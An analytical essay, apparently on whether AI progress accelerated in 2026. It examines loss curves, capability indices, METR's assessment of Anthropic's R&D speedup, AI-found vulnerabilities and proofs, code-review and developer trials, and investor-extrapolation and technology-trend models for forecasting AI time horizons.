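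Changes in training data could also matter. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. They compared the models on question-answering benchmarks because loss on one fixed text would have been misleading when the training data differed. The same objection applies to OpenAI's curve. If OpenAI's newer training data contain more code that resembles its own, loss on its own code will fall faster than loss on other text.

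The main rival explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements together, and then used computing capacity it had been unable to use before. gw calls this the null hypothesis and thinks METR should have included it, but doesn't claim to know that it happened.

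The earlier part of the curve fits this account. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that the new improvement started with GPT-5.3. OpenAI had other priorities for some of that time. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, says OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, not smarter. AI Futures Project also guesses, in *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, that many of the company's products are modifications of a few base models. If so, the 13 points represent fewer separate pretraining efforts than they seem to, which is reason for even more caution about inferring a hinge.

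If OpenAI is only catching up, its loss should stop falling so steeply once it has closed the gap, whereas a lasting acceleration would continue, so the data can't yet distinguish the two. Suppose that without its difficulties OpenAI would have reduced loss by 0.06 a year. By February 2026, after a little over three years at 0.022, it would have been about 0.12 behind. With loss falling by 0.156 a year, the gap would shrink by 0.096 a year and close in about 15 months, in spring 2027. If the normal rate was 0.05 instead, the gap would close around December 2026. A curve that stays steep well past these dates would count heavily against gw's catching-up explanation.

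Anthropic's data provide an earlier check. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, published its loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR's reading is that Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, perhaps partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies used different texts, so their loss levels are not directly comparable. Anthropic's curve makes it harder to explain the whole acceleration by OpenAI's own troubles, but it suggests that those troubles explain much of the factor of seven. That factor is large because it divides the 2026 rate by a small earlier rate. If the earlier rate had been 0.044, the same fall in 2026 would have been an acceleration of three and a half times.

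AI may also have begun to speed up the research behind pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. But that would be a further change, and it wouldn't explain a break that OpenAI's models had already shown by early 2026.

### Why the capability indices show no break

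Broader measures don't show faster improvement from February 2026, though they might be expected to if base models began improving much faster then. The ECI record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and by 15.0 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The METR Capability Index (MCI), which Kinniment and colleagues used in METR's November update, has no break at that time either.

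On 5 December three METR researchers offered a possible explanation in a note that METR labels as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. As Techkoll describes it, models differ in the quality of their base model and in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they write while working on a problem. Models can use output tokens flexibly on the ECI and MCI, so both raise their scores, while loss measures only the quality of the base model.

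Suppose an index gained 14 points in 2025, 12 from better use of output tokens and two from better base models. In 2026 it might gain another 14, with four from better use of output tokens and ten from better base models. The index would continue in a straight line even though the contribution of base models had grown fivefold. Kaplan describes the first half of this pattern, in which large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised ECI scores but hardly changed loss.

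METR's idea is plausible and testable. If it is right, giving every model the same small allowance of output tokens should produce scores that stay fairly flat until early 2026 and then rise quickly. Until somebody runs that test, another possibility is that an index may tend towards straight lines because benchmark writers respond to new models and developers respond to new benchmarks. dprkay (2026) raises this suspicion about the ECI in *dprkay's Shortform*, also on LessWrong. If it is correct, the lack of a break in the index would be little evidence about whether capability had sped up.

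### One frontier, several companies

The record on a benchmark is the best score from any company, so it is a poor guide to whether any company has sped up. Suppose company A scores 150 and gains ten points a year, while company B scores 145 and gains fifteen. B overtakes A after a year, and the record's growth rises from ten to fifteen points a year although neither company has changed pace. When every company improves at a constant rate, the record's growth can speed up but never slow down.

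A total can also accelerate when the growth rates of its parts stay the same. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total accelerated as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

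In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist applies this thinking to the ECI. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, whose models dominated the record at the time. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company's slope roughly doubled once, so the two changes do not mean that frontier progress became four times as fast as before 2024.

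Epoch's scores broadly support the second break. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The second rate is 1.7 times the first, but that ratio is sensitive to the choice of dates. Anthropic had slowed to under nine points a year between February and September 2025, so some of the later speed was a recovery. Claude Opus 5 scored slightly below Fable 5 when it came out in late July, and extending the second period to that date lowers its rate to 19 points a year.

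The cause of the break matters more than the exact ratio. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's break shouldn't simply be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, which OpenAI got a year earlier. Many people credit AI coding agents with speeding up Anthropic's research, but nobody gave that explanation for OpenAI's similar break in 2024, when agents were much weaker. If the two breaks had the same cause, Anthropic's may be a gain that each company makes once, whereas if AI assistance caused Anthropic's, better models could keep adding to it.

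### The dispute over METR's chart of Anthropic

The best-known evidence for AI assistance is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They found that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate therefore depends heavily on the choice of method, which the 95% interval doesn't capture, and the lowest figure is close to 1, which would mean no acceleration.

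When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's older models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first explanation would mean that some of the apparent acceleration was not real.

dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways, partly out of worry that the trend lines were steering readers. One version allows a jump when Anthropic developed its much larger Mythos models, followed by a new slope. The new slope is then 1.63 times the old one, and if AI assistance is given ten weeks to take effect, 1.69 times. METR's analysis argues against a jump alone, but a jump together with a smaller change in slope fits the data well. dprkay's own guess is that Anthropic progressed about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached double speed only recently. dprkay also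 admits that the whole pattern could be noise that happens to match what people expected.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. That answers the objection that Anthropic progressed faster simply by using more chips. It doesn't fully answer nostalgebraist's objection, because a company can devote a larger share of its compute to reinforcement learning while its total compute grows at the usual pace.

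Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. A forecaster can reasonably treat faster progress at Anthropic as likely, but a doubling caused mainly by AI is still a hypothesis.

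### Temporary gains and lasting ones

A real acceleration can still end. To judge whether it will last, a forecaster has to identify what grew unusually fast and work out how long that growth can continue.

Progress can speed up temporarily when a developer shifts more of its training compute to reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer's total training compute quadruples every year, and in one year it also raises the share spent on reinforcement learning from 5% to 50%. Reinforcement learning then gets 40 times as much compute, which is more than five doublings. The next year the share stays at 50%, so the increase is only fourfold, or two doublings. If every doubling brings the same improvement, progress from reinforcement learning slows by more than half, even though total compute still quadruples. Models keep the earlier gain, so the later trend is higher than the old one but no steeper.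 dprkay suspects that the share may already be too high to double again.

The ECI record has not yet shown that slowdown. Its slope stayed near 15 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026, a long time for a single burst. But different companies held the record during those months, and if their one-off gains came at different times, the record could keep rising steeply for longer than any one company's burst lasted. We would learn more by checking whether OpenAI's own slope has started to fall than by checking the record.

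Higher spending per task can also raise scores, so it needs a similar check. A comment on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* proposes comparing how fast the cost of running the models doubles with how fast the time horizon doubles. If both double every four months, then after a year the models can do tasks eight times as long at eight times the cost, so an hour's worth of human work costs the same as before. If the cost doubles every three months instead, it rises sixteenfold, and each hour's worth of work costs twice as much. Progress of the second kind stops when customers or investors refuse to pay more. The post itself concludes that most recent progress is probably not of this kind.

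Research budgets also limit any acceleration that depends on researchers using ever more AI tokens. From a chart that OpenAI published, dprkay estimates that token spending by an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to $7,500 a day. At that pace, it would pass $7 million a day within a year. Even if the real cost is a tenth of the listed price, OpenAI could afford only a few more doublings. The acceleration must therefore slow soon unless tokens become much cheaper or each one contributes more to the research.

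## Checking for results outside the benchmarks

Developers know which benchmarks exist and can train models to score well on them. If a gain in capability is real and general, it should also appear in outcomes that no AI developer designed or scored, such as the number of security flaws people find in widely used software.

These outcomes respond to AI at different speeds, so a missing result counts against AI only once it has had time to appear. The delays below are rough estimates.

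| Outcome | Who or what judges it | Delay after models improve |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions to old open problems in mathematics | Mathematicians or a proof-checking program | Days to months |
| Records in public optimisation contests | Fixed scoring rules | Days to weeks |
| Code that projects accept | The projects' maintainers | Days to weeks |
| Newly disclosed software vulnerabilities | The software's maintainers | Weeks to months, because disclosure usually waits for a fix |
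| Attacks that use those vulnerabilities | Security agencies and firms | Months to years |
| Finished software and scientific papers | Users and readers | Months to a few years |
| National productivity | Statistical agencies | Years to decades |

### Public discoveries

In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR plotted every public data series they could find in computer security, mathematics and algorithms, and looked for changes in slope around January 2026, when they thought AI's effects might become visible. They counted all discoveries, whether or not anyone credited AI, so their results do not depend on companies' accounts of what AI contributed. For mathematics they mainly used lists of open problems mathematicians had already compiled, and for optimisation they chose seven records with long histories of improvement. AI agents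 gathered and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that mistakes probably remain.

Disclosures of software vulnerabilities rose sharply in 2026. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026. AI found at least 18 of the 39. The count for cURL, a tool for transferring data, rose from 9 in 2025 to 36 by late June 2026, and the number rated above low severity rose from 2 to 14. Microsoft was disclosing vulnerabilities at about 2.5 times its 2025 rate, but it credited AI for only 1.3% of them, so the cause of its increase is less certain.

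Part of this increase may have come from people spending more on looking for flaws because AI excites or frightens them. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in model credits for finding and fixing flaws. The flaws are still real, but a larger search would have found more of them even with last year's models. Attackers have also used fewer of the new discoveries than the totals might suggest. The security firm VulnCheck counted 45% more disclosed vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers were known to have exploited. It cautions that attacks often come months or years after disclosure.

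METR found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated too, but by less. By August, AI had helped to solve three problems from METR's five main lists, including the Jacobian conjecture from Stephen Smale's 1998 list of problems for the next century. Just under two problems a year were solved from Ben Green's list of 100 between 2019 and 2025, so a few extra solutions are only weak evidence of acceleration. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the preprint server arXiv almost doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743, but the increase could come from faster writing as much as from more discoveries.

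Progress did not clearly speed up in any of the seven optimisation series. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, and its developers credited a language model with one change, which made the program 0.6% faster. METR found this puzzling because researchers had reported in January that a simple AI system improved the best known result on all five optimisation problems they tried. Secrecy may explain part of the discrepancy. For example, OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 with work that made its text generation over 15% more efficient, and no public series records gains of that kind. But secrecy is a poor explanation for Stockfish, because nobody has much commercial reason to hide an improvement to a chess program. Perhaps few people have spent much on AI for these contests.

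### The autumn's proofs

METR's cautious assessment of mathematics was out of date within two months. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved around 6% of them. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45%, so the rate depends heavily on which problems are counted.

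OpenAI did not spend extraordinary sums on most of these results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each of the 372 results cost about eleven times that including failures, still less than a few months of a mathematician's salary.

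OpenAI did not use the standard procedure for one October result. The model proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that about six weeks later, Anthropic's models proved a generalised form of the hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable proof. The Riemann hypothesis is on three of METR's five lists.

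On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the same conjecture, that the permanent of a matrix, a close relative of the determinant, has no arithmetic circuits of polynomial size. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic showed a circuit for an n × n matrix must have size at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)), while OpenAI showed a weaker bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The different bounds suggest that the companies worked separately, which makes it hard to attribute the progress to one company's peculiar methods or publicity.

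One of the flat optimisation series moved too. It tracks the best proved exponent for matrix multiplication, which determines how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices. METR had recorded the exponent as 2.371339, after six improvements since 2010 that lowered it by only 0.0024 in total. On 24 November OpenAI released a paper arguing that the exponent is exactly 2.25. A computer has checked part of the proof, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). If the whole proof holds, the drop is about fifty times as large as the previous six combined. This is the only one of the seven series where progress consists of proving theorems, so the result is weak evidence about the other six.

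### Why hype cannot move a checked proof

A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that this is meant to remove expertise and persuasion from the process. OpenAI and Anthropic both used Lean, a programming language for such proofs. Anyone can rerun the check, and the result does not depend on who wrote the proof or how much publicity it received.

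Old open problems also avoid several weaknesses of benchmarks. Problems such as the Riemann hypothesis were posed long before language models existed, so they weren't chosen to suit them, and no model could have memorised an answer that nobody had found. A company can spend more to find a proof, but the proof must still be correct.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, but this is usually far easier than checking the proof. For the October zeta result, the statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function in Lean's standard mathematical library.

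Leech and colleagues count complete Lean proofs for 42% of the October problems, and Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. The others depend on ordinary checking, and some have already failed it. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn papers and a construction that the other two needed. Fourteen more papers needed repairs. Human mathematics contains mistakes too. The startup Axiom Math found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers when it formalised the classification of finite simple groups.

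A correct proof can still be of little use to people. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent years trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems. OpenAI's model proved it, but Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical application for any of the October results, though he expects some to follow once mathematicians understand the ideas. The proofs are very strong evidence that models can find new and difficult arguments, but much weaker evidence about how well models do work that can't be checked exactly.

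### Passing tests and passing review

In software, researchers can directly compare an automatic check with human judgement. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source projects, uses tests to decide whether a model's code change works. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of those projects whether they would accept 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

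They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. The rejection rate of about one half already accounts for strict or inconsistent reviewers. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's standards, while others broke other code or did not fix the original problem.

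The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers normally revise their work after review. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models could do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the rejection rate may be quite different now.

Whether the gap between test scores and approval rates is growing matters more to a forecaster than its size. Approval rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but when METR included only record-setting models, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. The study is good evidence that the benchmark overstated how useful models were, but not that it overstated how fast they were improving.

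### How much faster developers work

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers did some of their tasks with AI and some without. AI made the tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The trial became a standard argument against AI hype, and it is still a good reason to distrust people's reports of their own speed.

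METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February (METR, 2026). For ten developers from the first trial, AI reduced the time per task by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For 47 new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants chose not to submit some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

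Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's work and 60% on the other half. If the developer submits only the first half, the trial will show a saving of 10% instead of the true 35%. The slowdown measured in 2025 therefore no longer fairly describes AI's effect on developers, but the follow-up does not establish how large the speed-up is.

### What companies report about themselves

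Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. False statements in such a filing carry legal penalties, so the figure is probably accurate as Anthropic defines it. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had reasons to publish its most impressive numbers. The figure shows that Anthropic relies on Claude for real work, which benchmark scores can't show.

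The share of code that Claude writes does not show how much more work gets done. If an engineer used to write 100 lines a day and still produces 100, but Claude now writes 90 of them, Claude's share is 90% and output has not changed. The share also does not measure how long people spend instructing Claude and reviewing its code, or whether the code is worth having.

Output per person is more informative. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), in a METR note with which some colleagues disagree, estimates the effect on a researcher's total output:

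U = M^β

Here M is the increase in code and β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is 0.5, U is about 2.8. The formula assumes that AI speeds up only coding and that each new line is worth as much as an old one.

The second assumption is doubtful. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold increase is really 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. Staff may also produce code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5. Overall progress would rise by less, because research needs computing power as well as researchers.

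Kwa's estimate for an eightfold increase in code per engineer stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions about how easily coding can substitute for other work. The estimate is less stable for larger increases. Anthropic's October filing put daily code per engineer at over 45 times the 2024 level. At 45 times, Kwa's equations give anything from 3.7 to 12 over the same range of assumptions, so that figure is much less informative about research than an eightfold increase.

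Outsiders can check some such claims when the code is public. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, to reproduce each change to OpenAI's Codex software. By these estimates, on a small but growing share of working days, one contributor's changes would have taken more than 24 hours to produce without AI. This method avoids counting lines of code, but it depends on AI models' estimates of human effort.

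### Slow statistics and late payoffs

Sceptics reply that useful tools should increase finished output, and that slow productivity growth shows claims of rapid progress to be hype. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this view. Using arXiv records and the full text of about 70,000 papers, Brand found in June that the number of papers had grown explosively only in AI. The number of theorems per paper was flat. Proofs from 2025 contained at least as many errors as earlier ones, including simple algebra mistakes that a language model could have caught. Brand also cites Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI increased developers' lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on software releases.

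Economists who study general-purpose technologies expect a long delay before productivity rises, because firms must first reorganise, as they did for electric motors and computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Less than a decade later, US productivity growth picked up strongly. Adoption can reduce measured productivity at first. If a firm of 100 people moves five of them from serving customers to redesigning its work, output per employee falls by about 5% until the redesign raises output.

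The historical argument is sound, but forecasters could use it to excuse any disappointing number for decades, so those who rely on it should decide in advance what would count against it. Outcomes with short delays should change first, as vulnerabilities and mathematics did in 2026. Software releases should follow within a few years. If the number of releases stays flat while code per engineer keeps multiplying, the sceptics' explanation will look much more plausible.

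For now, weak productivity statistics should change a forecast only slightly. Suppose they are 90% likely if AI's usefulness is mostly hype, and 75% likely if it is real but slow to spread. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely would then put the chance of hype at only 55%. The statistics would become more informative if developers claimed to have systems that could do whole jobs unaided. Firms could adopt such systems with far less reorganisation than electric motors required, so a long delay in productivity gains would be a good reason to doubt the claim.

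## Correcting for extrapolation from recent gains

Good measures show how fast AI has improved, but a forecaster still has to decide how far to project that improvement and how much weight to give the most recent gains. Investors make similar decisions about share prices badly. Their mistakes are a useful but limited warning, because prices respond to expectations in a way that technologies do not.

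### What investors expect

*Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (Greenwood and Shleifer, 2014) compared six American surveys of stock market expectations. Three covered individual investors, and the others covered consumers, chief financial officers and the writers of investment newsletters. The data run from 1963 to 2011, although only the newsletter series spans the whole period.

The groups mostly agreed with each other, and their optimism rose and fell with the market's recent returns. After share prices rose by 20% in a year, investors in Gallup's survey expected about 1.8 percentage points more from the next year. Their expected return peaked at 14.3% in January 2000, two months before the dot-com crash began. It was lowest, at 3.9%, in February 2009, a month before a long recovery began. *The Return of Survey Expectations* plots Gallup's series against the market's return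 over the previous 12 months, and the two lines nearly coincide.

Investors also had short memories. Greenwood and Shleifer fitted the rule

expected return = a + b × Σ wⱼ × (return j quarters ago), with wⱼ proportional to λ^j

and found an average λ of 0.56. A return from four quarters ago therefore counted about a tenth as much as the latest one.

High expectations tended to come before low returns. For each extra percentage point of return that investors in Gallup's survey expected, the market's return above the risk-free rate was about 2 points lower over the next 12 months and 7.5 points lower over the next 36. The 12-month result could easily be chance. The 36-month result is statistically much stronger, but Gallup's data contain only about five separate three-year periods. The relationship was negative in all five surveys with enough data for the 36-month test, and clearly so in two.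 There is good evidence that optimism did not predict high returns, but weaker evidence that it predicted low ones.

People's survey answers seem to reflect what they believed, since they put more money into share funds when they reported more optimism, although some economists distrust surveys because the answers depend on wording. Adam, Matveev and Nagel (2021) point out that leading theories of rational investors predict the opposite of the survey pattern, with investors expecting the highest returns in bad times.

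### How extrapolation makes a boom and a collapse

Barberis, Greenwood and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation and bubbles*, built a model of a market with such investors. Extrapolators expect the next price change to be a weighted average of past changes, with weights that shrink by a constant factor θ each quarter:

X(next) = θ × X(now) + (1 − θ) × (latest price change)

Here X is the price change that extrapolators expect. Barberis and colleagues set θ at about 0.9, based on survey evidence. Extrapolators make up 70% of the investors in the model and also give about 10% weight to whether the asset looks expensive. The other 30% are fundamental traders, who buy when the price is low compared with the asset's expected payment and sell when it is high. Nobody can bet on a fall, so a trader who thinks the asset is too expensive can only leave the market.

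The asset makes one payment, at the end of 50 quarters. Good news about that payment arrives in four successive quarters and then stops. The table shows the boom as calculated from the model's equations, without a small random element that hardly affects the result here.

| Quarter | News about the payment | Expected change, X | Fundamental value | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.9 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
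| 11 | +2 | 0.9 | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| 12 | +4 | 1.1 | 71.8 | 72.1 |
| 13 | +6 | 1.5 | 78.7 | 80.4 |
| 14 | +6 | 2.2 | 85.6 | 93.3 |
| 15 | 0 | 3.3 | 86.5 | 103.9 |
| 16 | 0 | 4.0 | 87.4 | 111.4 |
| 17 | 0 | 4.3 | 88.3 | 115.4 |
| 18 | 0 | 4.3 | 89.2 | 116.1 |
| 19 | 0 | 3.9 | 90.1 | 113.6 |
| 21 | 0 | 2.5 | 91.9 | 102.4 |
| 23 | 0 | 0.7 | 93.7 | 93.4 |

At first the good news raises the price by the right amount. Extrapolators see the rise, expect more and buy, while the fundamental traders sell to them and hold the price down. By quarter 13 the fundamental traders have sold everything and can no longer do this. The price then rises for four quarters after the last good news, and ends up 30% above fundamental value.

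The boom ends without any bad news. Once only extrapolators hold the asset, the overpricing is roughly 9X − 12, so it can grow only while X grows. If X stayed at 4.3, the price would rise by just 0.9 a quarter, which is the normal growth in fundamental value as the payment gets closer. Extrapolators expecting a rise of 4.3 would then lower their expectations and buy less, so the price cannot settle at a high level. By quarter 23 it has fallen far enough for the fundamental traders to return.

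A related theory, diagnostic expectations, applies to news of any kind. People give too much weight to outcomes that recent news has made more likely, even if those outcomes are still improbable. One version of the rule is

judged odds = correct odds × (correct odds / odds before the news)^d

where d measures the overreaction and is zero for someone who judges correctly. Suppose a forecaster gave very fast AI progress a 20% chance, and a new model justifies raising it to 30%. With d equal to 1, the forecaster would raise it to 42% instead. The revision is in the right direction but more than twice as large as it should be. If the next few models bring no surprises, the forecast drifts back towards 30%. Someone who keeps raising a forecast after each impressive release and lowering it again a few months later is probably making this mistake.

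### Why technology is different

A share price reflects what investors expect. If a share will be worth $110 in a year, someone who buys it at $100 earns 10%. If enthusiasm has raised the price to $108, the next buyer earns less than 2%, even if the company does as well as everyone hoped. Greenwood and Shleifer note that surveys can be useful for predicting inflation and employment but predict share prices badly, perhaps because prices adjust to what people believe.

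The losses of investors who extrapolated from recent gains are no evidence that extrapolating a capability trend will fail. METR's tasks are equally hard whether or not people expect models to pass them. High expectations attract investment, which would tend to prolong a technological trend rather than reverse it.

Short memory is still a danger for AI forecasters. One who weighted the past as those investors did would base about 90% of a forecast on the latest four quarters. That could be too much, depending on how steady technological trends are, which researchers have tested on other technologies.

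### How well technology trends predict

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and DNA sequencing. They treated the logarithm of each cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n

where μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. A lucky year leaves the technology permanently ahead, so the forecast starts from the latest value instead of returning to an old trend line. For a forecast h years ahead from m years of data, the variance of the error is

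K² × (h + h²/m)

The first term comes from the shocks of the next h years. The second comes from errors in estimating μ, which matter more the further ahead one looks. A five-year forecast has a variance of 10K² with five years of data and 6.25K² with 20. If K is also estimated from the same m years, the variance is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3).

To test this, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts from past dates, each looking up to 20 years ahead and using only the previous six years of costs. The errors grew with how far ahead they looked, much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about double the prediction because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Forecasts improved with more data, up to 16 years of past changes, the longest window in their main comparison. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting useless. For solar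 panels, whose cost had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, Farmer and Lafond gave a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013.

These results are a little too encouraging, because Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly improved over the whole record. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known to drop one of them, nuclear electricity, which became two to three times more expensive. For decades, expert forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

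Projecting costs from cumulative production instead of time doesn't help much. Some forecasters do this on the theory that industries learn by making things, but *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

### From 12 hours to a working month

In February 2026 the best measured model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. A time horizon of one working month (167 hours) is 3.8 doublings away, and one working year (2,000 hours) is 7.4. Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time gives a date, but METR's estimates of the doubling time depend heavily on where the data start.

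| Data used | Doubling time | 167 hours | 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 2.0 years (early 2028) | 4.0 years (early 2030) |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 1.4 years (mid-2027) | 2.6 years (autumn 2028) |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 0.9 years (early 2027) | 1.8 years (late 2027) |

METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day estimate. The interval accounts for chance in which tasks METR chose, but not for random variation in progress itself, which Farmer and Lafond's formula describes.

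To use the formula, we need K. Technologies that improved faster had larger shocks, and across the 53 technologies K was roughly 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly rate of improvement, measured in natural logs. A 196-day doubling is a rate of 1.29 a year and a 131-day doubling is 1.93, which give K values of about 1.0 and 1.5. Both rates are well outside the original data, where the fastest technology, DNA sequencing, improved at 0.84 a year. METR's record gives some support for the higher K. The best horizon hardly changed between March 2023 and March 2024, then grew about 17-fold in one year and 12-fold in the next. The standard deviation of those three changes, in natural logs, is also about 1.5, though the sample is very small.

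Two years ahead, the 196-day trend predicts a horizon of about 160 hours. With seven years of data, the range within one standard deviation is 32 to 790 hours. The 131-day trend predicts about 570 hours, with a range of 38 to 8,700. The next table uses these ranges to estimate the chance that the horizon is above each level.

| Date | 167 hours, 196-day trend | 167 hours, 131-day trend | 2,000 hours, 196-day trend | 2,000 hours, 131-day trend |
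|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | 11% | 34% | under 1% | 3% |
| February 2028 | 49% | 67% | 6% | 32% |
| February 2029 | 73% | 81% | 27% | 57% |
| February 2030 | 84% | 87% | 51% | 72% |

The choice of trend matters a lot for early dates but little for later ones. The two trends' chances of passing 167 hours by 2030 are only three percentage points apart, because the faster trend rests on less data and has larger shocks. The true ranges are probably wider. If errors are as large as they were in Farmer and Lafond's tests, the 196-day forecast could be off by a factor of ten rather than five in either direction at one standard deviation. The starting point is also uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours, which at a 131-day doubling would by itself move the 167-hour date anywhere from August 2026 to late 2027.

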